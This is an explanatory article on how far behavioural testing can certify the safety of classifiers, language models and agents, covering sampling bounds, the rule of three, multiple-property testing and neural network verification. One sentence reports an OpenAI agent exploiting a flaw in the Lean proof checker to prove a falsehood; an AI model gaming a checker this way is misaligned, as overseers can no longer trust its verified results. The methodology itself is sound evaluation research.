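# Does the Size of the Output Space Change What Behavioural Safety Testing Can Guarantee?

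## Classifiers, generators, agents and the kinds of safety claim

Behavioural safety testing means running an AI system on chosen inputs, observing what it does, and inferring how it will behave when nobody is checking. Classifiers, which pick one label from a short fixed list, are the simplest systems to test this way. Many systems that now raise safety concerns write text instead, or act on computers by writing text, and nobody could list everything they might produce. It is disputed whether that difference changes what testing can guarantee.

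A system's output space is the set of everything it could produce for a given input. An image classifier that sorts pictures of handwritten digits into the labels 0 to 9 has ten possible outputs for any picture, and a tester can write a verdict for each one before the test begins. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. If its vocabulary holds 128,000 tokens, it has 128,000^128, or about 10^654, possible answers that are 128 tokens long. *CSV-Decode* (2025) reports that recent models typically have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, which would put the count between about 10^577 and 10^692. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that a language model's output space is infinite in theory. It is finite in practice only because developers cap the length of a response.

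### How the three kinds of system produce outputs

In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Bollig describes a classifier as a network that computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The same input always gets the same label.

A generator writes a sequence of tokens one at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, accordingly defines a large language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over strings. To produce a string, the network reads the prompt and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A random draw picks one token according to those probabilities, and the program appends it to the text. The network then reads the longer text and assigns fresh probabilities, and the loop continues until the draw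 lands on a special stop token or the text reaches its length limit. The probability of a whole response $s = t_1 t_2 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write as

$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

If a three-token response has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model produces it 9% of the time. So a tester who sends a prompt once sees one draw, and the next draw may differ. The possible outputs are far from equally likely. Most have very little probability, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that the violations sampling rarely observes lie among these improbable responses.

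An agent is a generator whose outputs act on an environment over many steps, and whose later inputs depend on those actions. The environment might be a web browser, a codebase or an email account. In the notation of *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), an agent that has taken $t$ actions has a record $\tau_t = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_t, o_t))$, where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is what the environment returned. It draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the task $x$ and on that whole record:

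$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t).$$

The complete record of a run is its trajectory. In traditional reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the actions usually come from a discrete set (left, right, brake). The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the actions of an agent built on a language model consist mainly of generated tokens, so the number of possible trajectories multiplies with each action. An agent that takes 50 actions of 128 tokens each could take them in about 10^32,686 ways, not counting the environment's replies. The tester also loses some control over the inputs, because the tester sets the task and the starting environment, but after that the agent's actions help determine what it reads next.

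### Testing and proof

A behavioural test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's technology regulator, calls this output testing. The tester treats the application as a black box and checks whether its overall behaviour meets expectations.

In formal verification, the verifier writes a precise mathematical description of the system and of the requirement, and an algorithm then determines whether the system meets the requirement. Suppose a program starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and prints the result, and the requirement is that it never prints an odd number. A tester who watches a million steps sees only even numbers but has no guarantee about the next one. A proof covers every step, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number,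 and no even number is odd. Kang and Kim (2026) describe this as the usual form of a safety proof in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, whose title uses logicians' symbols for claims about every case ($\Pi_1$) and claims that some case exists ($\Sigma_1$). The prover finds an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out a violation. The proof then covers every run without checking each one.

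Passed tests never prove a claim about all inputs in this way, but a single failed test refutes one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

A tester who checks every case and knows that the list is complete, however, does have a proof. Real machines have finite memory, so in principle this is always possible. But a machine with $n$ bits of memory can have up to $2^n$ states, and Kang and Kim conclude that for the person doing the checking, a finite set too large to list is practically no different from an infinite one. The inputs of a language model raise the same difficulty. The number of texts up to length $n$ grows exponentially with $n$, and Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier who can only query the model would, in the worst case, need a number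 of queries proportional to the number of texts. The digit classifier has a small output space, but it is no easier to test exhaustively. If its pictures measure 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^1,888 possible pictures.

Kang and Kim list four assumptions behind a safety proof: that the program checking the proof is sound, that the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, that the formal definition of safety captures what people meant by it, and that the mathematical model matches the deployed system. The first can fail in practice. A recent version of the proof checker Lean fixed three flaws that AI testing had found, and an OpenAI agent had already used one of them to prove a falsehood.

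The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) defines assurance broadly, as the process of determining whether a system performs as expected, and concludes that quantitative and formal methods cannot currently give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Safety claims about these systems therefore depend heavily on tests, which the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says provide no formal guarantees but remain crucial.

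### Universal, rate and set claims

A universal claim states that no failure occurs on any input in a stated set. For a classifier, the standard example is robustness. In Bollig's formulation, the classifier must give each picture in a reference set the same label as every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. For a generator, a universal claim might be that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens leads the model to print a particular password.

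Language models usually turn their raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Rounding aside, a model that samples from those unmodified probabilities has some chance of writing any string, including the password, so the generator's version of the claim is false. The claim can be true if the developer changes how the model picks tokens, for instance by always taking the most probable one. Alternatively, the claim can allow a small probability of an unacceptable response. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe when the probability of an acceptable response reaches a chosen threshold. A universal claim about a generator can then say that every prompt in the set is safe in this sense.

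A rate claim is a claim, made at a given confidence, that the failure rate on a given distribution of inputs is no higher than a given limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify AI systems on such claims. The regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and a statistical test would then check whether the system stays under the limit. They cite the precedent of aviation, where the probability that a flight-control function fails must be no more than 10^-9 per operating hour. For an image classifier, a rate claim could be that a random change of limited size to a picture produces a wrong label at most once in 10,000 times, at 95% confidence.

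Generators already receive grades of a similar form. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, whose top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses be violating. The published grading scale gives no confidence level for that figure, so the grade is an incomplete rate claim.

A generator's failure rate also depends on whether it counts responses or prompts. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others has the same failure rate per response, 1%, as a model that fails on 1% of its responses to every prompt. But if a prompt counts as risky when more than 0.5% of its responses are violations, 1% of prompts are risky for the first model and 100% for the second. For a deterministic classifier the two rates are equal, because each input either always fails or never does. Wadhwa and colleagues count risky prompts, and their main result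 is a rate claim that gives a lower bound on failure instead of an upper bound. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their distribution were risky, on every task and for every model they tested.

A rate does not have to come from sampling either. Gross used a model checker, a program that analyses a mathematical model of a system, to compute the probability that small neural networks meet a requirement in simple simulated environments. The result is exact up to a small numerical error. So the choice between testing and proof is separate from the choice between a universal claim and a rate claim.

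A set claim is a claim that a reported set of answers contains a correct one with a given probability. A digit classifier might report "3 or 8" for a smudged picture, with a guarantee that such sets contain the right digit at least 90% of the time. A medical question-answering model might return five candidate answers, with a guarantee that 90% of the time at least one is correct. The guarantee covers only the set as a whole, so the other four answers may be wrong or even dangerous.

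### The four parts of a claim

Each of these claims rests on a safety property, a judge, a set or distribution of inputs, and a confidence level.

A safety property is a rule that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. The term comes from the study of program correctness, where it has the narrower meaning that a bad thing never happens. Under Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's 1985 definition, which Kang and Kim follow, the bad thing must happen at an identifiable point and be impossible to undo, so a finite part of a run is enough to show a violation. "The agent never deletes the customer database" is a safety property in this sense, but "the agent eventually files the report" is not, because however long we wait, the agent could still file it later.

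The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an output breaks the safety property. For the digit classifier, the judge only has to compare the output with a label, because a person has already done the harder task of identifying the digit. Bollig remarks that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the neural network. For generators, Wadhwa and colleagues allow judges ranging from a string match to a trained classifier or a second language model, and their guarantees hold only relative to the judge the tester picked. For example, a string match for a password will pass a response that spells the password backwards.

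A safety claim needs to specify the inputs it covers because it does not apply to any others. AILuminate's safety test, for example, uses single prompts with single replies, so its grades do not cover long conversations. For a rate claim, the inputs a system receives in testing form the test distribution, and those it receives in use form the deployment distribution. A rate measured in testing applies to deployment only to the extent that the two distributions match.

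The confidence level measures how reliable the procedure behind the claim is. At 95% confidence, a testing procedure would produce a true bound in at least 95% of repetitions. For a set claim, the stated probability takes the place of the confidence level. A proved universal claim has no percentage, and how far to trust it depends on the proof's assumptions.

| Claim | Safety property | Judge | Inputs | Confidence |
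|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, classifier | Small changes leave the label the same | Comparison of two labels | Every picture within $\varepsilon$ of a reference set | Certain, if the proof's assumptions hold |
| Universal, generator | The response omits the password | String match | Every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens | Certain, if the proof's assumptions hold |
| Rate, classifier | The label is correct after a random change | Comparison with a human label | Random changes of limited size | 95% |
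| Rate, generator (AILuminate) | The response violates none of 12 hazard categories | Several evaluator models combined | 12,000 private prompts per language | None on the grading scale |
| Set, classifier | The set contains the right digit | Comparison with a human label | Pictures from a stated source | 90% |
| Set, generator | At least one of five answers is correct | A doctor or a reference answer | Questions from a stated source | 90% |

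### Four views on output size

There are four main views on whether the size of the output space changes what testing can guarantee:

- Output size makes no difference, because a judge turns every output into a pass or a fail, and the statistics of passes and fails are the same for a paragraph as for a label.
- Open-ended outputs remove guarantees, because the proofs that work for classifiers rely on a short list of labels and on a definition of failure that someone can write down in advance.
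- Inputs set the limit for classifiers and generators alike, because the failures that matter most may occur only on rare or deliberately hidden inputs that no test happens to include.
- Developers should restrict what a system can output, because guarantees that are out of reach for free text become available again when the permitted outputs are few or follow a fixed form.

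## The view that output size makes no difference: sampling bounds on failure rates

To test a rate claim about a language model, a tester repeats one simple step. The tester draws a prompt from the test distribution, the model writes one response, and the judge marks it as a pass or a fail. Let $D(p)$ be the probability of drawing the prompt $p$, and let $\mu_p(s)$ be, as before, the probability that the model answers it with $s$. The probability that a trial fails is then

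$$\theta = \sum_{p} D(p) \sum_{s \,:\, \text{judge fails } s} \mu_p(s).$$

Whether the inner sum covers one unacceptable response or 10^653 of them, the result is a single number between 0 and 1. Each trial is equivalent to flipping a coin that lands on "fail" with probability $\theta$, and so is each trial of a digit classifier. It is impossible to tell from a list of passes and fails alone which system produced it, so no conclusion drawn from the list can depend on the number of possible outputs. This is the main argument for the view that output size makes no difference, and it is mathematically correct.

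Opinion polls work for the same reason. A random sample of 1,000 voters gives about the same margin of error in Iceland as in India, because the margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size.

### When every trial passes

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent trials and all of them pass. If the failure rate is $\theta$, one trial passes with probability $1-\theta$, and all $n$ pass with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. At a failure rate of 1%, a run of 100 passes has a probability of 37%, so it would surprise nobody. A run of 299 passes has a probability just under 5%. To get a bound at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

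$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true failure rate were above $\theta_{\max}$, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, as 95% confidence requires.

The formula has a simple approximation. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-\theta) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and for small $\theta$ the logarithm of $1-\theta$ is close to $-\theta$. So $\theta_{\max}$ is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They took published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The data were still compatible with such an injury in up to 0.4% or 12%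 of operations, depending on the series. The approximation is close even for a sample of 20 patients, where it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of trials that a tester needs, all of them passes, to rule out a given failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
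| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10^-9 | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The same table applies to a spam filter with two possible outputs and to a language model with 10^654. The last row corresponds to the aviation limit for flight-control failures, counting each hour of operation as one trial. To show by testing that it meets this limit, a single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure.

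Engineers already use this calculation for systems whose behaviour nobody could list. RAND, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a fatality rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that this could take hundreds of years of test driving. By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Driving that far is therefore feasible, but it would establish the bound only if none of the miles involved a death and the software stayed the same throughout.

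Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, described the same calculation for ordinary software but found it hard to believe that size plays no role. If a program passes 45 random tests, the tester has 90% confidence that it works at least 95% of the time, whatever the program does. Hamlet thought that the number of tests should depend on the size of the program and of its input domain, and that 45 seemed much too low. He argued that every input to a large program may be a special case, so good behaviour on one input is no evidence of good behaviour on another.

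But the bound holds even if inputs do not resemble each other, because it limits the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails. Random draws measure that total whether or not the failures form a pattern. Hamlet's intuition is right about a different claim, that the program fails on no input. A program that fails on one input in a trillion will almost certainly pass 45 tests, or 45 million, and a larger input domain can contain more such failures.

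Hamlet also disliked having two probabilities in one result, because it is unclear which one to improve. The same 299 passes support a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, 1.5% at 99%, or 0.23% at 50%. A developer could make a system look four times safer by quoting the bound at 50% confidence instead of 95%, so a bound on the failure rate means little without its confidence level.

### When some trials fail

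The statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general version in 1934. If $k$ of $n$ trials fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \theta^j (1-\theta)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $j$ failures. When $k = 0$, the sum reduces to $(1-\theta)^n$, as in the zero-failure case. For a two-sided 95% interval, the tester allows a 2.5% probability of error at each end. The upper end solves the same equation with 0.025 on the right, and the lower end is the failure rate at which $k$ or more failures have a probability of 2.5%.

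Testers can still establish a bound after seeing a failure, but they need more trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials if none fail, about 4,740 if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail. The tester has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because someone who keeps adding trials until the bound looks good enough will report false bounds more than 5% of the time.

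*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state of mind, gives an example with real failures. Human raters checked 360 cases and found 13 safety failures, a rate of 3.6% with an exact 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. Among the 90 cases from Claude models, they found 3 failures, a rate of 3.3% with an interval from 0.7% to 9.4%. The second interval is about twice as wide because it is based on a quarter as many cases.

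Many evaluations of language models calculate error bars with a simpler formula that assumes the average of many trials roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these error bars shrink to zero width when no trial fails, so 20 passes in 20 trials would imply that failure is impossible. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, error bars that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper also considers the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary, and recommends either the Wilson interval, which is approximate, or a Bayesian one. The extra width is easier to defend for a safety certificate, because the Clopper-Pearson interval reaches at least its stated confidence at every possible failure rate. The choice hardly matters when no trial fails. A Bayesian who initially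 considers every failure rate equally likely gets an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for one extra trial.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to language models, one prompt at a time. They asked two models about making an explosive, allowed answers of up to 128 tokens, and stopped after 1,000 tokens in total. Neither model gave a harmful answer in this sample. The upper bound was 26.4% for Microsoft's Phi-4 at most settings, and between 3.8% and 5.2% for a small Llama model. The bounds differ because Phi-4's answers were longer, so fewer of them fitted into the token budget. The two-sided formula gives 26.4% for 12 answers and 3.8% for about 95. Longer answers use more tokens per trial, but each trial counts equally towards the bound whatever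 its length.

Public safety benchmarks are large enough only for the top of the table. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A clean run on the largest of the eight test suites compared, which has 2,100 prompts, would give 0.14%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of a clean run on AdvBench.

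Kaur also measures how much evidence a clean run provides. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This supports the view that output size makes no difference, because the shortfall depends entirely on how rare the harm is, and the number of possible responses does not appear in any of Kaur's formulas.

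### Testing many properties at once

So far the tester has had one safety property, but a system that can write anything can fail in many ways. A developer may want a bound on how often it reveals passwords, another on how often it recommends a dangerous dose, and many more. If each of $K$ bounds has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be much higher than 5%.

The standard remedy relies on the fact that the probability that at least one bound is false is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The tester therefore divides the 5% equally and allows each property an error of $0.05/K$. With no failures on any property, the number of trials becomes

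$$n = \frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{-\ln(1-\theta)} \approx \frac{\ln K + 3}{\theta}.$$

The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of $K$, the number of properties. For a bound of 0.1%, one property takes 2,995 trials, a thousand take 9,899, and a million take 16,803. The tester can check the same responses against every property, so a thousand properties need only 9,899 responses. The judge, however, has to give nearly 10 million verdicts, one for each property on each response.

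Researchers who certify language models already divide the permitted error this way. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does so to choose instructions for a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks some of a model's inputs or outputs. It counts the attacks that get past the guardrail under each of $N$ candidate instructions, then computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each candidate with $1/N$ of the permitted error. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, splits the error in half to compute two bounds from one set of samples.

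The logarithm is cheap only if the tester chooses the properties before seeing the outputs, or at least without using them.

### Testing every property at once

Suppose the tester wants bounds that hold for every conceivable property. A property sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, so a system with $N$ possible outputs has $2^N$ properties. The digit classifier has ten labels and therefore 1,024 properties, and about 9,900 trials cover them all at the 0.1% level. The required number of trials depends on the logarithm of the number of properties, which is about $0.69N$, so for large systems it grows roughly in proportion to $N$. With 10^654 possible outputs, the formula gives about 10^657 trials.

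A cleverer method might need fewer, but statisticians have shown that in general none comes close. They measure the difference between an estimated distribution $E$ and the true distribution $P$ by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outputs:

$$d(E,P) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s} |E(s) - P(s)|.$$

As Lin (2022) notes in *How Does Independence Help Generalization?*, this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when the two distributions agree to within $\varepsilon$ on the average of every function with values between 0 and 1. These functions include every pass-or-fail property, so estimating all failure rates to within $\varepsilon$ at once is the same task as learning the whole output distribution to within $\varepsilon$. According to *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019), a number of samples proportional to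 $N/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, and Lin cites classical results that any method that works for every distribution needs about that many.

Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss*, give a bound for a tester who uses the observed frequencies as the estimate. After $n$ samples, the estimate's total variation distance from the true distribution is on average at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{(N-1)/n}$. This bound falls to 1% at 22,500 samples for ten possible outputs, and at about 10^657 samples for 10^654 possible outputs. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that if the output space is infinite, no fixed number of samples is enough for every distribution.

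Real language models are not the worst case, since most of the probability lies on a small fraction of the possible responses. But Han and colleagues also found that even for distributions with limited entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, the worst-case error of the best method shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore means squaring the number of samples, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Lin describes a much larger reduction in the samples needed when the parts of an output are independent of each other. If each of the 128 tokens in a response were an independent draw, the number of samples would grow with 128 times the vocabulary size, about 16 million, instead of with 10^654. But each token a language model generates depends on the ones before it, so this reduction does not apply.

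These figures apply to properties of the output alone. If a property can also depend on the input ("this picture must not get the label 7"), the tester has to count pairs of inputs and outputs. The digit classifier then has at least 10^1,888 outcomes, and learning their distribution is as infeasible as it is for the language model. A small output space makes it feasible to bound every property only if the properties don't depend on the input.

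This matters when a tester defines the harm only after testing. Suppose a tester collects 3,000 responses, all different, from a model that spreads its probability over a vast number of responses, and then defines a failure as any response not among those 3,000. The test contains no failures, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, yet nearly every response in use will be a failure. That definition is artificial, but a tester who reads the transcripts and then draws the line for "dangerous medical advice" just beyond the worst answer has done something similar, and the clean result is equally worthless.

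The bound holds in full for a harm defined after the test, as long as the definition does not draw on the transcripts. If a new law defines a harm and its drafters never saw the transcripts, for example, the tester can have the judge check the old responses against the new definition. If the definition does draw on the transcripts, the tester can get a valid bound from a fresh sample of 2,995 responses. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they want to detect and the decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy, as medical researchers do for clinical trials.

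A tester could even run enough trials in advance to cover harms that are defined only later. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 10^1,021 possible texts of 200 tokens, but the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of that figure. About 2.4 million trials would support a 0.1% bound on the failure rate for every harm that can be defined in 200 tokens and has no instance among the responses, provided that the judge is fixed beforehand and always reads a definition the same way. The judge would have to check only the definitions that somebody proposes. Covering every property would take an infeasible number of trials because some properties, such as being on a list of 3,000 particular responses, have no short description.

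### What the bounds assume

The sampling bounds assume a correct judge, independent trials and a test distribution that matches deployment. People who test classifiers make the same assumptions, so a defender of this view can grant that all three may fail and still deny that output size is the reason. The assumption of a correct judge is the hardest to defend for open-ended text. If the judge misses half of the failures, the true failure rate can be twice the bound.

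Trials are not independent when a benchmark contains many variants of the same prompt. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants per family and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, a set of prompts gives about as much information as an independent set 29% of its size, which would make AdvBench's 520 prompts equivalent to about 150 independent ones. If the test distribution almost never includes the prompts on which a model fails, the model can also pass every trial and still fail on most of the prompts it receives in use.

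## The view that open-ended outputs remove guarantees: proofs about classifiers

A test run with no failures supports a claim about a system's failure rate but never proves that the system has no failures. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no input in a stated set causes a failure, including inputs that nobody will ever test. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model never writes anything harmful. On the view that open-ended outputs remove guarantees, a developer who moves from labels to text gives up this kind of proof.

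### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often prove about a classifier is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave its label the same. Let $f_j(x)$ be the score that the network gives label $j$ on input $x$, and let $y$ be the label of a particular input $x_0$. The network is robust around $x_0$ within distance $r$ if

$$f_y(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\| \le r \text{ and every label } j \neq y.$$

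With $k$ labels, the whole requirement is $k-1$ inequalities, one for each label other than $y$, so the digit classifier needs nine. For pictures, the distance is often the largest change to any single colour value, so a distance of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The standard input language for verifiers can express little beyond a range for each input number, a range for each output number, and comparisons between output scores, as Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe in *The CAISAR Platform*. They attribute the field's focus on robustness to the difficulty of stating more ambitious properties.

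### How a verifier proves it

Many of the networks in this research are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. So each neuron has two possible states. If we know the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and standard algorithms can determine exactly whether another class's score can match the predicted class's score.

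A small network from Bollig's lecture notes shows the method. It has two inputs and three ReLU neurons, and computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

Suppose this is the score of label B, label A always scores 1.5, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The verifier has to prove that A always scores higher than B. It starts with a quick estimate of each neuron's range. The first two neurons output at most 1 and the third outputs 0, so B scores at most 2. That bound is too loose for the proof because it treats each neuron separately, and the first two cannot both reach 1 on the same input.

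The verifier then splits the problem on the state of the first neuron. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the score is $(x_1 - x_2) + x_2 = x_1$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the score is $x_2$, which is also at most 1. The network outputs label A in both cases, so the verifier has proved the result for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

Given enough time, a complete verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop at the quick estimate and return "unknown". A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90. Good estimates make most of the splits unnecessary, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

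Guy Katz and colleagues made this practical in 2017 with Reluplex, which extends a classic algorithm for linear problems and splits on a neuron only when necessary. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five inputs, such as the distance and angle of the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

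### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108.

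The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Picture classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 picture classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
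| Picture generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of 200 problems undecided. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. However, the organisers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples from that benchmark, so it would rarely expose a verifier that wrongly reports a proof.

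Verifiers do make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one, and a tool with a bug in its handling of counterexamples gave 955. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out another gap, which is that verifiers are usually built for exact real-number arithmetic, while deployed networks round their results at every step.

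### A universal claim from testing alone

All of these proofs use the network's weights, so they are not behavioural tests. Randomized smoothing reaches a universal claim about a classifier using only its inputs and outputs. The tester adds random noise to each number in the input, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, runs the classifier on many noisy copies, and reports the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the input smaller than

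$$r = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the reported label. Here distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction $p$ of the area to its left.

The formula works because the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so the label probabilities can only change gradually as the input moves. In the worst case, moving the input by a distance $d$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $d/s$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by $d/s$, and the two probabilities become equal at distance $r$. With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

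The tester doesn't know $p_A$ exactly, but can bound it with the Clopper-Pearson method. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then $p_A$ is at least 0.997 at 95% confidence, and the radius is at least 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the lower bound on the radius rises to about 2.01. The result is a universal claim because it covers every input within the radius, but it holds only at the stated confidence level because it depends on a random sample. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is usually somewhat less accurate than the original.

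A large output space shrinks the radius because a generator spreads its probability over so many responses that no single one gets a large share. If the most common response had a probability of 1% and the runner-up 0.9%, the same noise would give a radius of only 0.01. Sorting the responses into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would reduce the outputs to two labels and restore a useful radius, but the tester would still need a way to add small amounts of noise to a text.

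### Small changes to a text

A slightly altered picture usually still shows the same thing, but a small change to a text can change its meaning. "Take two tablets" and "Take ten tablets" differ by one word, while two sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common.

Researchers therefore measure distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to represent a text. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) examines this approach for classifiers that must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. It describes two problems. Most points near a sentence's embedding are not the embedding of any sentence, so a proof about a small region around it may cover almost no real text. Enlarging the region takes in more sentences but makes the proof harder.

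The other problem is that sentences with different meanings can have similar embeddings. In their example, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot. If both sentences lie in the same neighbourhood, proving that the classifier gives them the same label also proves that it misclassifies one of them.

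Casadio and colleagues got better results by drawing a box around the embeddings of several paraphrases instead of choosing a distance in advance. The sentence classifiers in the table come from this line of work. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples. A counterexample inside a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

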